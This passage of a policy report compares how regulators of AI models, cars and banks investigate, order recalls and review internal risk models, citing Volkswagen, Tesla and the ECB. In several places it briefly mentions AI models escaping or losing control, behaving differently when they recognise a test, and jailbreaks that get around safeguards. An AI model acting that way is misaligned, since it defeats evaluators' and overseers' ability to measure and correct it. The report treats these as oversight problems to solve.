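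Under Article 21, the authorities apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

A company facing a suspension as a penalty can ask for a hearing under China's general law on administrative penalties. It can then seek a review by a higher authority or go to court. As in the EU, suing does not normally put the decision on hold.

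The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory's internal tests therefore need no filing. The rules also would not cover an escape like OpenAI's, though China's computer crime and cybersecurity laws could still apply. Because of this exemption, prior approval protects the public from a chatbot's output much better than it protects other organisations from a model still in development.

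### South Korea: broad orders and very small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates AI that generates content, AI in sensitive fields such as health care, and "high-performance AI". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes high-performance AI as advanced systems that exceed set thresholds and could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

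Article 40 of South Korea's AI law lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a company if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint (Korea Legislation Research Institute, English version, 2025). Officials can demand material. They can also inspect the company's premises and records, which the Commission cannot do when it investigates a model provider under the EU AI Act. But Article 40 doesn't mention testing models, so the ministry would probably depend on the company's cooperation for that.

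If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) says the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. The company should normally receive notice and a chance to comment first, under the country's general law on administrative procedure, and it can challenge the order in court.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The company in the earlier example, with its €5 billion a year, earns that much in about two minutes. If such a company ignored a suspension order in South Korea, the fine alone would give it almost no reason to comply. Damage to its reputation and to its relations with the government would matter far more.

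The law firms disagree about whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley includes refusal among the grounds. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only three grounds under Article 43(1):

- failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI;
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, if the law requires one;
- ignoring a corrective order.

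If that list is complete, refusing an inspection carries no penalty by itself, and the ministry would have to find a breach by other means before it could issue an order. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a company that breaks the rules for AI in sensitive fields is fined only if it then disobeys an order.

The duty to appoint a representative at least gives the ministry someone to contact. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that helps exporters, the duty can apply to foreign companies with at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in South Korea. A foreign company that has been fined for ignoring an order may also have to appoint a representative.

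For now, the ministry is hardly using these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it postpones investigations and fines except in exceptional cases. The law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period also covers corrective orders. Companies can therefore expect little enforcement before late January 2027.

### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

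It began without any statutory power to demand a model, and relies on agreements with developers. These can give it more than ordinary customers get. In September 2025, OpenAI described what it had provided for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse:

- versions of a model with safeguards removed;
- details of protections that were still prototypes;
- the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger.

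The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which OpenAI fixed.

Voluntary testing may also make engineers more candid, because the institute can't fine their employer for what they show it. A company that expects a penalty has reason to have its lawyers check every answer.

But the company decides which models the institute sees, when, and for how long. When the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, both warned that their time and resources had been limited. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it can't delay the release. It also has to consider whether it would lose access to the next model if it criticized the developer harshly in public. A developer that dislikes the institute's findings can ignore them, so it doesn't need a hearing or a court to challenge them.

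Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from government. The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

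## Product safety: how authorities test cars and order recalls

The AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from EU product law, which gives authorities several powers that the Commission lacks over general-purpose models. Cars are the closest comparison because they now depend heavily on software. Volkswagen used its cars' software to cheat in an official test, and Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update.

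### The general powers over products

Article 14 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation requires every member state to give its authorities a minimum set of powers for dealing with unsafe or non-compliant products. An authority checking an electric toy, for example, can demand its design documents and software, inspect the factory unannounced, buy the toy in a shop under a false name, and take it apart to see how it works.

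Under Article 16, the authority must act if a product is liable to endanger its users' health or safety, or if it breaks EU rules. A product that meets every standard can therefore still face a recall. The authority first tells the company to correct the problem by a deadline. It can require anything from a warning label to the destruction of the product. If the company doesn't act or the danger persists, the authority must make sure the product is withdrawn, recalled, banned or restricted.

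The AI Act applies these powers to AI systems, but for general-purpose models it borrows only the hearing rights in Article 18. The Commission's powers over models are therefore narrower in some respects:

| Power over ordinary products | Does the Commission have it over general-purpose models? |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and software | Yes, including source code and weights |
| Investigate on its own initiative | Yes |
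| Enter premises and inspect without notice | No |
| Obtain samples under a false name | Not expressly |
| Reverse-engineer a sample | Not expressly, but it can demand access to the model's internals |
| Require a withdrawal or recall | Yes, by a request to the provider |
| Ban or restrict the product if the company fails to act | No, it can only fine the provider |
| Have websites remove or block the product, as a last resort | No |

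When inspectors buy a product covertly, the company can't prepare a special version for them. AI Office staff could probably open an ordinary chatbot account, but the provider's terms may forbid the attacks they want to test, and the provider could close the account. Once the Commission formally demands access, the provider knows that an evaluation is coming, even if it can't log the tests.

Member states may also let their authorities recover from the company the cost of testing a non-compliant product. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act have no such rule for models, although testing a frontier model can cost far more than testing a toy.

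### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in California. The council expected American diesels to be clean, and hoped to show European regulators that carmakers could meet a strict emissions limit on real roads.

The engineers installed portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes, including motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car, a Volkswagen Passat, between Los Angeles and Seattle. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ran the two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers in its laboratory. The results for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were:

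| Car | In the official test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the legal limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory result | At or below the limit, except in hilly country |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The BMW's results were strong evidence that a diesel could do better in real traffic.

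The engineers published their results in May 2014 but couldn't explain them. The cause was in the engine software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, for instance, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

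Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall in the United States to update the software, but California's regulator tested repaired cars in May 2015 and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after both regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

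American law requires prior approval for a car's emissions but not for its safety, and this requirement gave the regulators their leverage. The Commission doesn't have this leverage over an AI company, because the company doesn't need its approval to sell the next model.

The deception resembles the behaviour of an AI model that recognises a test, but Volkswagen's engineers had written a rule that other engineers could find. Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software in *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known pattern of the official test. The weights of a neural network don't normally contain a rule that people can read in this way. Access to the weights lets evaluators run more kinds of test, but it may not show why a model behaves differently when tested.

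### What the EU changed after the scandal

In the EU, a national authority must check and approve each new type of car for both safety and emissions before it can be sold, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. Before September 2020, only the authority that had approved a car could order a recall, according to the trade news site Just Auto. To do so, it might have to admit that it had approved a car designed to cheat in tests, and the manufacturer could be one of its country's largest employers.

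The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) replaced this system on 1 September 2020. It made five main changes:

- Every member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, and at least five in total. A fifth of the tests must concern emissions, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself. It paid for two new laboratories and extra staff at its Joint Research Centre, Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* reports.
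- Manufacturers must give outside testers access to a car's software protocols, as legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]* describes.
- Member states can act against a non-compliant car on their own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it, and the Commission can order a recall across the EU.
- The Commission can fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, unless a member state has already punished the same breach.

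Owners don't have to pay for the repairs, a summary by the European Parliament adds.

The minimum number of tests guards against inaction by authorities. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must test at least 70 vehicles the next year, even if no one has complained. Article 92 of the AI Act provides only that the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so the office could evaluate none for ten years and still comply.

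The fines can also grow much larger than those for AI models. A manufacturer that sold 100,000 non-compliant cars would risk up to €3 billion. Under the AI Act, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks at most €600 million, however many people use its model. A carmaker would reach that amount with 20,000 non-compliant cars. A per-user fine would be hard to apply to AI, since a careless chatbot user and a terrorist would count the same.

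### What the Commission's own tests have found

The Commission had tested cars before it received these powers. In 2018 its scientists measured the emissions of 19 vehicles in the laboratory and on the road, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Contribution to the EU market surveillance*. They used a method for finding defeat devices, such as Volkswagen's software. The method includes driving a car in conditions that differ from the official test, to check whether its emissions are low only in the exact test conditions.

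Test results under the new regulation have mostly been good. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre found no breaches in its standard emissions tests, in the laboratory or on the road. One vehicle failed a durability test, which checks whether emission controls still work as a car ages. Some pilot tests for fuel vapour also indicated possible breaches, but every vehicle passed the official test. A separate programme, described in the Centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report*, has checked vehicle safety since February 2019.

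The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any carmaker under the regulation, perhaps because so few cars failed its emissions tests. The threat of tests and fines may have made manufacturers more careful, but a better official test probably helped too. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on real roads, which they can't pass by using software that detects test rollers.

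### From investigation to recall in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but checks afterwards. In September 2026, it began examining how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), one question is how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

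If the agency suspects a safety defect, it can go through the following steps:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects complaints, crash reports and information from the manufacturer.
2. In an engineering analysis, it studies the crashes in more depth and may test vehicles and compare them with competitors' models.
3. If it still believes there is a defect, it asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.
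4. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can make an initial decision that a defect exists. It publishes its reasons and holds a public meeting, where the manufacturer and anyone else can respond.
5. It can then make a final decision and order a recall.

The agency rarely orders a recall. In April 2023 it asked the supplier ARC Automotive to recall millions of airbag inflators that could explode, and ARC refused. The agency made an initial decision covering about 52 million inflators in September and held a public meeting in October. In July 2024 it issued a revised initial decision rather than an order.

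Both sides have reasons to settle earlier. If a manufacturer resists an order, the government has to prove the defect in court, where the judge decides the question afresh. The government lost such a case in the 1980s, when it tried to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million cars because their rear wheels could lock too early during braking. The Commission would be in a stronger position, because its decisions stand unless a court annuls them.

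Most recalls are formally voluntary, because a manufacturer that agrees to one avoids an official finding that injured drivers could use against it and gets to propose the repair. Manufacturers begin many recalls before the agency has investigated. But once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, the law requires it to notify owners and provide a free remedy.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The agency opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas using the system and stationary emergency vehicles. It moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

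NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes how investigators examined 956 crashes. They set aside 489, for instance because the data was insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
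| The car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

The investigators also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. They concluded that people trusted Autopilot because it was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, but that its checks on whether drivers were paying attention were weak. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

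The agency presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided on 5 December to recall the cars and filed its report a week later, 851 days after the investigation began. The Commission, by comparison, took 718 days to fine X. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says the company acted "voluntarily" and "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

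The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla sent them a software update over the internet, starting on about 12 December, so their owners didn't have to take them to a garage. The update made warnings more prominent, checked the driver's attention more strictly in some situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the rules. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

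An AI company could change a model on its own servers at least as quickly. A recall doesn't have to take the product away from customers. Likewise, after a worrying evaluation, the Commission could ask a provider for a better safeguard and leave the model on the market.

### Whether the update worked

Installing an update on nearly every car doesn't prove that it solves the problem. On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests as reasons.

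In May, NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency had found 20 crashes involving updated cars, including some from each of the three groups. Its test centre had covered the camera that watches the driver, compared cars with and without the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

One of the changes was also optional for cars already on the road. It let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, and if they steered by accident, the whole system switched off instead of only its steering. This made it clearer that they had to take over. But owners had to turn the option on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving.

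These were early concerns, and the agency had not found that the recall had failed. Twenty crashes among two million cars could be an improvement, depending on how far people had driven with Autopilot on. The agency therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage, broken down by whether Autopilot was on and whether the car had the update.

The AI Office could face the same problem when a provider adds a filter to a model. The provider could prove that it had installed the filter for every customer without proving that the filter stopped the dangerous answers. Repeating the original evaluation would be a better check, unless the provider had trained the model on the test questions.

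Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the agency's concerns, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the agency asked why they weren't part of the recall. If a company fixes a defect quietly, owners may never learn about the danger, and the regulator doesn't get the chance to check the remedy. AI providers also change their models and filters often, so the AI Office would need a record of the changes to know which version it had tested.

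### Where the driver-assistance investigations stand

The agency has since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also drives in cities but still needs a driver's supervision, and to Tesla's driverless taxis:

| Subject | Vehicles | State |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and dust | About 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations with Full Self-Driving on | About 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
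| Moving a car remotely with a phone | Nearly 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 |
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Closed in July 2026 |
| Driverless taxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition under review |

NHTSA reports that its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Cameras can fail to see the road properly in such conditions, and the agency is examining whether the system detects this and warns the driver in time. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation of traffic violations includes cars driving through red lights, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

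Other cases ended without an order from the agency. It had reports of about 100 crashes involving the remote-driving feature, but these mostly happened at low speed and hurt nobody. Tesla had also updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency closed the braking investigation after more than four years because it saw little danger to drivers, Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports.

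Members of the public can also start a case by petition. The school-zone petition relies on three videos from social media, and nobody has reported a crash. The agency must still accept or reject it within 120 days, by about 21 January 2027, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The AI Act's rules for models give ordinary users no similar way to start a case.

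As well as Tesla's software fixes, the agency has looked into those of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had solved its cars' problems with school buses. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, CBT News reports.

### What the agency can demand from Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gives an idea of what a detailed request about an AI model could look like. The agency sent it to Tesla on 2 July as part of the investigation into poor visibility. Its 24 numbered questions ask for, among other things:

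- emails, chats and meeting notes about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us";
- the size of the datasets used to train and test two safety features, with ten random examples of each condition that triggers them;
- how often these features miss poor visibility or report it by mistake;
- any relevant change Tesla may release in the next 120 days;
- whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk imply that the system can do more than it can.

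Tesla had 41 days, until 12 August, to answer. Under Article 91, the Commission could ask an AI provider many similar questions, such as how often a filter misses dangerous requests. It could also ask for the messages in which engineers discussed whether that rate was acceptable.

Incomplete or late answers can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would cost roughly $10 million a year. If each of the 24 questions counted as a separate violation, Tesla would reach the maximum after about seven months. The AI Act allows a much larger fine for a big company, but it has no working daily penalty.

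### Cars have a specification and an agreed test

Authorities can often judge a car against a precise rule. Under a US standard, the rear-view camera must show an image within two seconds of the driver shifting into reverse. In 2026 Tesla recalled nearly 219,000 cars because the image could take up to 11 seconds to appear, according to S&P Global's *Tesla recalls nearly 219,000 vehicles in US to fix glitch*. Because the standard set a time limit, nobody had to argue about whether the delay was dangerous. Anyone with a stopwatch could repeat the test, and Tesla could use it to check its repair.

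A general-purpose model has no such specification. Its provider can't list everything people will use it for, and its abilities depend on the instructions and tools they give it. A model that fails at a hacking task in a chat window may succeed once someone connects it to a computer and lets it try a hundred times. Experts also haven't agreed on a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. Compared with a carmaker whose camera is too slow, a provider therefore has much more room to dispute how the Commission tested its model and what the result means.

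Car regulators also deal with defects that no standard describes, so the difference is smaller than it looks. In Tesla's report on the Autopilot recall, for example, both spaces for the federal standards involved are marked "not reported". The agency had no official limit on how much a driver-assistance system may encourage inattention, and it based its case on crashes, a comparison with other cars and misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. Article 16 of EU product law also lets authorities act on a danger alone.

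An American court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Wheels* (1975). Wheels had been breaking on General Motors pickup trucks, and the company blamed owners for overloading them, often with heavy camper bodies. The court held that a significant number of failures can establish a defect even if the government can't identify the engineering fault. Failures caused by misuse also count if the manufacturer could reasonably have expected that misuse.

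An AI regulator could reason similarly about jailbreaks. Providers know that some users will try to get around a model's safeguards, so banning this in the terms of use would be a weak defence if a simple trick worked. The regulator could collect incident reports, compare the model with its competitors and ask whether the provider should have foreseen the misuse.

This works best for harms that happen often. OpenAI lost control of its agents often enough for a regulator to look for patterns, as the American agency did with 467 crashes. This approach works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the regulator can't wait for a significant number of attacks. The regulator would have to rely on evaluations, which would require at least rough agreement on what counts as a dangerous result.

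Comparisons with competitors also have limits. Autopilot stood out because other manufacturers' systems required more of the driver. If every leading AI model has the same weakness, a comparison will make each of them look normal. Under Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities also cannot treat a product as a serious risk solely because a safer one exists.

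## Bank supervision: how supervisors examine banks' own models

Large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need, and supervisors approve, inspect and sometimes correct those models. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so a bank profits if its model understates the risk of its loans. An AI provider that tests its own model has a similar incentive, because an alarming result could lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release.

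A bank's model is therefore most comparable to an AI provider's assessment of its model's risks, not to the AI model itself. In both cases, the supervisor checks risk estimates made by a company that benefits when those estimates are low.

### How a model determines a bank's capital

For each group of loans, the bank's model estimates how many borrowers will default within a year and how much the bank will lose on each defaulted loan. A formula in EU law uses these estimates to calculate the bank's losses in a year so bad that it should happen only once in a thousand.

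Suppose a bank has €10 billion of home loans. Its model estimates that 2.7% of borrowers default in an average year and that the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan. The formula puts defaults in the very bad year at about 21.4%. Interest payments should cover losses from the ordinary 2.7%, so capital has to cover losses from the other 18.7%. The bank therefore needs €374 million of capital (18.7% × 20% × €10 billion).

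Banks multiply this amount by 12.5 to get their "risk-weighted assets", about €4.7 billion here, because the basic capital requirement is 8% of those assets. Banks also have to hold buffers on top of the 8%. If this bank's total requirement is 12%, it needs about €561 million of capital for these loans.

A bank may use its own model only with the supervisor's approval, and it needs approval again for material changes. Without approval, it must use a standard method with risk weights fixed by law. The supervisor can therefore reject a model without closing the bank. The AI Act has no such fallback for a provider whose tests the AI Office doesn't trust.

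### The European Central Bank's powers

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area, with a dedicated team for each. Its powers come from the European Union's Regulation 1024/2013, and they go well beyond those the Commission has over providers of general-purpose AI models:

| Power | ECB over banks | Commission over model providers |
|---|---|---|
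| Questioning staff | Yes | Only through requests for information to the provider |
| Inspecting premises | Yes, without notice if necessary | No |
| Acting before a breach | Yes, if a breach is likely within 12 months | It can request a restriction, but mitigation only after an evaluation |
| Removing managers | Yes, if they don't meet the legal requirements | No |
| Stopping the business | It can withdraw the bank's licence | It can request the withdrawal or recall of a model |
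| Maximum fine | 10% of group turnover, or twice the profit from the breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A bank with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €2 billion. The regulation explicitly counts the parent company's consolidated turnover, while the AI Act leaves this open. If a bank disobeys a decision, the ECB can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for up to six months.

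If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the EU courts can review whether it is necessary.

The early measures are the most useful comparison with AI regulation. The ECB can make a bank hold more capital, give up a risky activity or reduce the risk in its "activities, products and systems". It can act before a breach, and also when a bank complies with every specific rule but manages its risks badly.

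Supervisors rarely withdraw a bank's licence. In March 2018 the ECB withdrew the licence of Versobank, an Estonian bank, at the request of the Estonian supervisor, which had found serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. Before the ECB withdraws a licence on its own initiative, it must give national authorities enough time to decide on other measures, including an orderly wind-up of the bank. No authority has a comparable role when a widely used AI model goes offline.

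### The hearing and the Administrative Board of Review

Before the ECB makes a supervisory decision, it must give the bank a chance to comment, normally within two weeks, and it may rely only on objections that the bank has been able to answer. The bank can see the file, apart from confidential information, and the ECB must give reasons for its decision. When an emergency threatens significant damage to the financial system, the ECB can make a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards.

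These rights apply to corrective measures as well as fines. A bank ordered to hold more capital can therefore see the evidence behind the order, while an AI provider facing a recall has no express right to see the evidence behind it.

A bank can also ask for a decision to be reviewed without going to court. The European Union's *Article 24 Administrative Board of Review* (2013) provides for a board of five people "of high repute", who may not be current staff of the ECB or of national supervisors. The board examines whether the decision complied with the regulation in procedure and substance. The *Decision of the European Central Bank* (2014) sets out the board's operating rules.

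The bank has one month to apply to the review board, which gives its opinion within two months. The ECB's Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account when it drafts a new decision, but the new decision can be identical to the old one. An application doesn't suspend the decision, although the ECB's Governing Council can suspend it if the review board proposes this. The bank can still go to the EU courts.

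Such a board would suit disputes about AI evaluations. Five specialists could check within weeks whether the evaluators had tested the right version of a model, while a judgment from the General Court often takes years. But the board can only persuade, so a provider with a strong case would still want to go to court.

### The review of internal models, 2016 to 2021

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors noticed that banks' models gave very different results for similar risks. The ECB began a review of the models in 2016 and published its results in the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). It was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had ever carried out:

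| | |
|---|---|
| Banks | 65 |
| On-site investigations | 200 |
| Shortcomings found | More than 5,800, about 30% of them serious |
| Binding decisions, issued or in preparation | 253 |
| Decisions that restricted or modified the use of a model | 74% |
| Effect on risk-weighted assets | Up by about €275 billion, or 12% |

The ECB couldn't examine every model, so for ordinary lending it chose those that covered the most money or seemed to perform worst. Every team used the same data requests and checks. The ECB also published a guide to how it interpreted the rules and received more than 1,000 comments on the draft.

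Some of the mistakes were simple. The ECB gives the example of a bank whose lending grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers, which in this example gives 2.7%, because the later years, when the default rate was lower, have more borrowers and so count for more.

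Other mistakes involved judgement. A bank must use at least five years of data, but the last five years may all have been good ones. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 0.8% over five good years and 1.6% over a period that includes the financial crisis. A bank that chose the shorter period had to justify its choice or change it.

The ECB found that its orders depended on how detailed the rules were. If a rule prescribed a calculation, the ECB could tell a bank to change its calculation, but if banks were free to design their own approach, the ECB more often told them to document, analyse and justify it. The AI Act gives providers much freedom in how they test their models, so orders about testing may well begin as demands for better explanations.

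### Time, staff and money

An average investigation took about 30 weeks, 14 of them at the bank. The rest of the time went mainly to checking the report for consistency with other reports and hearing the bank's comments. Teams averaged seven to nine people, depending on the type of risk. A supervisor always led the team, but outside consultants made up more than 40% of the teams that examined models for household and small-business loans.

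A team of nine for one investigation would take up more than a fifth of the AI Office's safety unit. A leading AI company may also release a new model before a 30-week investigation of the old one ends.

The review was due to take 15% of the ECB's 2017 supervision budget, according to GlobalCapital's *TRIM*. Banks fund this budget through fees. The ECB concedes that on-site investigations are costly but considers them the most effective way to find weaknesses in a model.

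Before the review began, the ECB already had too few people to handle all the requests to approve new and changed models. It combined 81 of the 200 investigations with such requests to save effort. A regulator that had to approve every material change to a general-purpose AI model could expect a similar queue.

### What a corrective add-on costs

A bank can need more than a year to rebuild a model. More than 40% of the ECB's orders allowed 12 to 18 months, and others allowed longer. To keep banks from having too little capital in the meantime, the ECB imposed "limitations" that applied immediately, many of which were multipliers. For example, if the ECB thought a model underestimated losses on defaulted loans, it typically made the bank multiply the estimate by 1.05 to 1.1.

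The bank with €10 billion of home loans shows the effect. Suppose it had made the averaging mistake, so the correct default rate is 3.1%, and the ECB also multiplies its loss estimate by 1.1:

| | Bank's model | Correct default rate | Correct rate and multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults in an average year | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Defaults in the very bad year | 21.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Loss on a defaulted loan | 20% | 20% | 22% |
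| Risk-weighted assets | €4.7 billion | €5.1 billion | €5.6 billion |
| Capital needed at 12% | €561 million | €609 million | €670 million |

The bank needs €109 million more capital for the same loans. It can keep lending, but it has good reason to repair the model quickly, because the multiplier applies until the ECB confirms the repair in writing.

Across all the models in the review, a 12% requirement on the extra €275 billion would come to €33 billion of capital. The €275 billion is an estimate that includes model changes the banks had asked for, and the ECB sometimes imposed a cautious minimum because nobody could measure the error reliably. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) therefore slightly overstated the finding when it described the €275 billion as risk that the banks had undercounted.

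### Examiners who never leave

In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Most banks must have a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Dedicated teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year.

A single examination can involve up to a dozen people and take six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). The examiners ask for documents, discuss what they mean and ask for more. If they find a problem, they usually send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank is expected to correct. They classify more urgent problems as "matters requiring immediate attention".

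Supervisors keep these findings confidential, and the bank may not publish them either. If depositors learned that examiners doubted a bank's finances, they might all withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners wanted to prevent. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the supervisor insisted that the bank fix the problem. An AI company can't suffer such a run, so an AI regulator would need other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping details of a weakness from hackers.

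If a bank doesn't correct a problem, the agency can seek a cease-and-desist order. It sends the bank a notice of charges, and an administrative law judge holds a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. The agency then decides, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. Most banks agree to an order without a hearing.

The agency can issue a temporary order along with the notice if waiting could make the bank insolvent or seriously weaken it. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it and can last until the main case ends. The bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it. An American bank supervisor therefore gets this power at the stage when the Commission can no longer order interim measures against an AI provider.

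### Silicon Valley Bank: problems found but not corrected

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups in California. Its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

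The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and published the results seven weeks later. The review blames the bank's managers first. It also finds that supervisors didn't fully understand how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did too little to make it fix the problems they had found.

In November 2021, examiners criticised the bank's preparations for a sudden loss of deposits. In the summer of 2022, they judged its governance deficient and began preparing an enforcement agreement, which still wasn't ready when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

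One of the problems was the bank's model of interest-rate risk. In April 2022 the model showed that rising rates could badly hurt the bank's income. The bank responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank had not sold any bonds. Supervisors did not formally criticise its interest-rate modelling until November 2022, four months before the collapse.

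Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that "Federal Reserve supervisors failed to take forceful enough action" before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). In his review, Barr partly blamed a change of policy under his predecessor. KQED reports that rules from 2019 had exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny, and that supervisors had become less assertive.

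The effect of the rules is easier to check than that of the culture. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the conclusions about supervisors' attitudes the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Barr also had a stake in the answer, since he wanted stricter supervision than his predecessor did.

Better access would not have helped the examiners much, because they already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. They lacked a measure that took effect on the day they reported a problem, as the ECB's multipliers do. An AI regulator could similarly request a temporary restriction, for example on a model's internet access, that would last until the provider repaired the faulty safeguard.

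### Whether to publish the test

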